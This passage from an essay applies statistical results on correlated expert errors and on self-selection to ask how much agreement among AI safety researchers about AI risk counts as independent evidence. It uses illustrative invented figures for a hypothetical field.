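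We can also express the loss from correlated opinions as a smaller number of independent ones. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If *n* experts each make an estimate, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, they are worth as much as this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With no correlation the answer is *n*, and with a perfect correlation it is 1. For 100 people with a correlation of 0.3, the calculation is 100 divided by 30.7, so they count as about 3. With a correlation of 0.05 they count as about 17. Recruiting more people of the same kind adds little, because the answer cannot exceed 1 divided by *r*. At a correlation of 0.3, even 1,000 people still count as about 3.

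The formula assumes that every expert is equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and that the experts share no common bias. It also applies only when the experts are estimating a number, such as a probability or a date. Clemen and Winkler focus mostly on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. Real communities have factions, which can help. If the 100 people formed two camps of 50, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each camp and none between them, they would count as about 6 independent experts, twice as many as a single camp.

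Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety researchers. Measuring it would require comparing their errors on many questions with known answers, which is possible for short-term forecasts but not for whether AI will end humanity. The figures of 3 and 17 therefore illustrate how much the correlation matters and are not estimates for the field.

But correlations between experts can be very high in other fields. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. It also describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages of advertising the magazine would sell, and the average correlation was 0.60. These figures are for the experts' judgements, not their errors. Experts who are all nearly right will also agree, so we can't put the figures directly into Clemen and Winkler's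 formula.

Broomell and Budescu's own model helps explain such correlations. Each judge in it takes a weighted average of the available evidence, with some random error. Suppose two judges see the same two unrelated pieces of evidence and make no random errors. If one gives the first piece twice as much weight as the second, and the other does the reverse, their opinions will still have a correlation of 0.8. People who have read the same few books could therefore agree a great deal even if they disagree about which arguments matter most. This could happen without a funder, though a funder that pays for the books and the reading groups may make it more common.

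### Entry that depends on the view

Selection is a problem in addition to correlated errors. If 1,000 people study the case for AI risk separately and a club admits only the 300 who find it convincing, its members will have formed their opinions independently. But their unanimity is worthless as evidence, because the club would have been unanimous however few people were convinced. The useful evidence is that 300 out of 1,000 were convinced, and an outsider who looks only at the club can't see the other 700.

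A milder filter leaves some information. Suppose that if AI were harmless, only 100 of the 1,000 interested people would worry about it. With fellowships that double the worried group's rate of entry, the field would have 40 worried members and 45 others, so 47% would be worried. If 300 people were worried, the figure would be 77%. An outsider who knew how the fellowships worked could therefore learn something from seeing 77%. The more entry depended on people's views, the less self-selection shows that the field's opinion is independent evidence, whether a funder, an employer or the entrants themselves did the filtering.

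The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has worked out how much information this kind of selection destroys. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error in a sample's average is exactly the product of three quantities:

ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether she is in the sample. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. It moves further from zero as entry depends more on the opinion. In a large population, even a tiny correlation can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in a survey before the 2016 election. At that level, answers from 2.3 million voters would have been about as accurate as a random sample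 of 400.

We can use the same method to measure how well the entrants' opinions represent those of the 1,000 interested people in the invented field. Without funding, the correlation between worrying and entering is 0.23, and the 95 entrants are as informative as about two people chosen at random. When fellowships double the worried group's rate of entry, the correlation rises to 0.44, and the 155 entrants are as informative as about one. Funding makes the sample less informative, but self-selection causes nearly all of the loss. People who cite self-selection to defend the field's agreement as independent evidence are therefore citing one of the main reasons to discount it.

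A good reply is that people in the field have spent years on the subject and may know things that other interested people don't. The worried ones may have looked at the evidence more carefully, in which case a filter that favours worry also favours knowledge. This might be correct, but agreement within the field can't establish it, because a filter that favoured worry alone would produce the same agreement. Establishing it would require separate evidence that the entrants understand the subject better, such as a record of accurate predictions about AI.

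Anyone who knew the entry rates could also correct for the filter. In the example, 120 worried people entered at a rate of 40%, so there were 300 worried people to begin with, and 35 others entered at a rate of 5%, so there were 700 of them. Doing this for the real field would require the opinions of people who applied and failed, or who considered applying and didn't. MATS has some of this information, because it scored how far its applicants agreed with its ranking of AI risks before choosing among them, but it doesn't have the opinions of people who never applied.

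### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

In the worst case for the field, a funder's outreach produced the worry, its fellowships admitted only the worried, and its workshops persuaded everyone else. Even then, AI might be as dangerous as the researchers believe. A student who learns from a sponsored textbook that smoking causes cancer still has a true belief. How people came to hold a belief affects how much weight their agreement deserves, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. If we discount the researchers' agreement, we have to judge the danger from the arguments and from what AI systems do.

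The same discount applies to agreement among people outside the field. When the fellowships favour the worried, 845 of the 1,000 interested people never enter, and 180 of them are worried. A critic who polled those 845 would find that 21% feared a catastrophe, compared with 30% of all 1,000.
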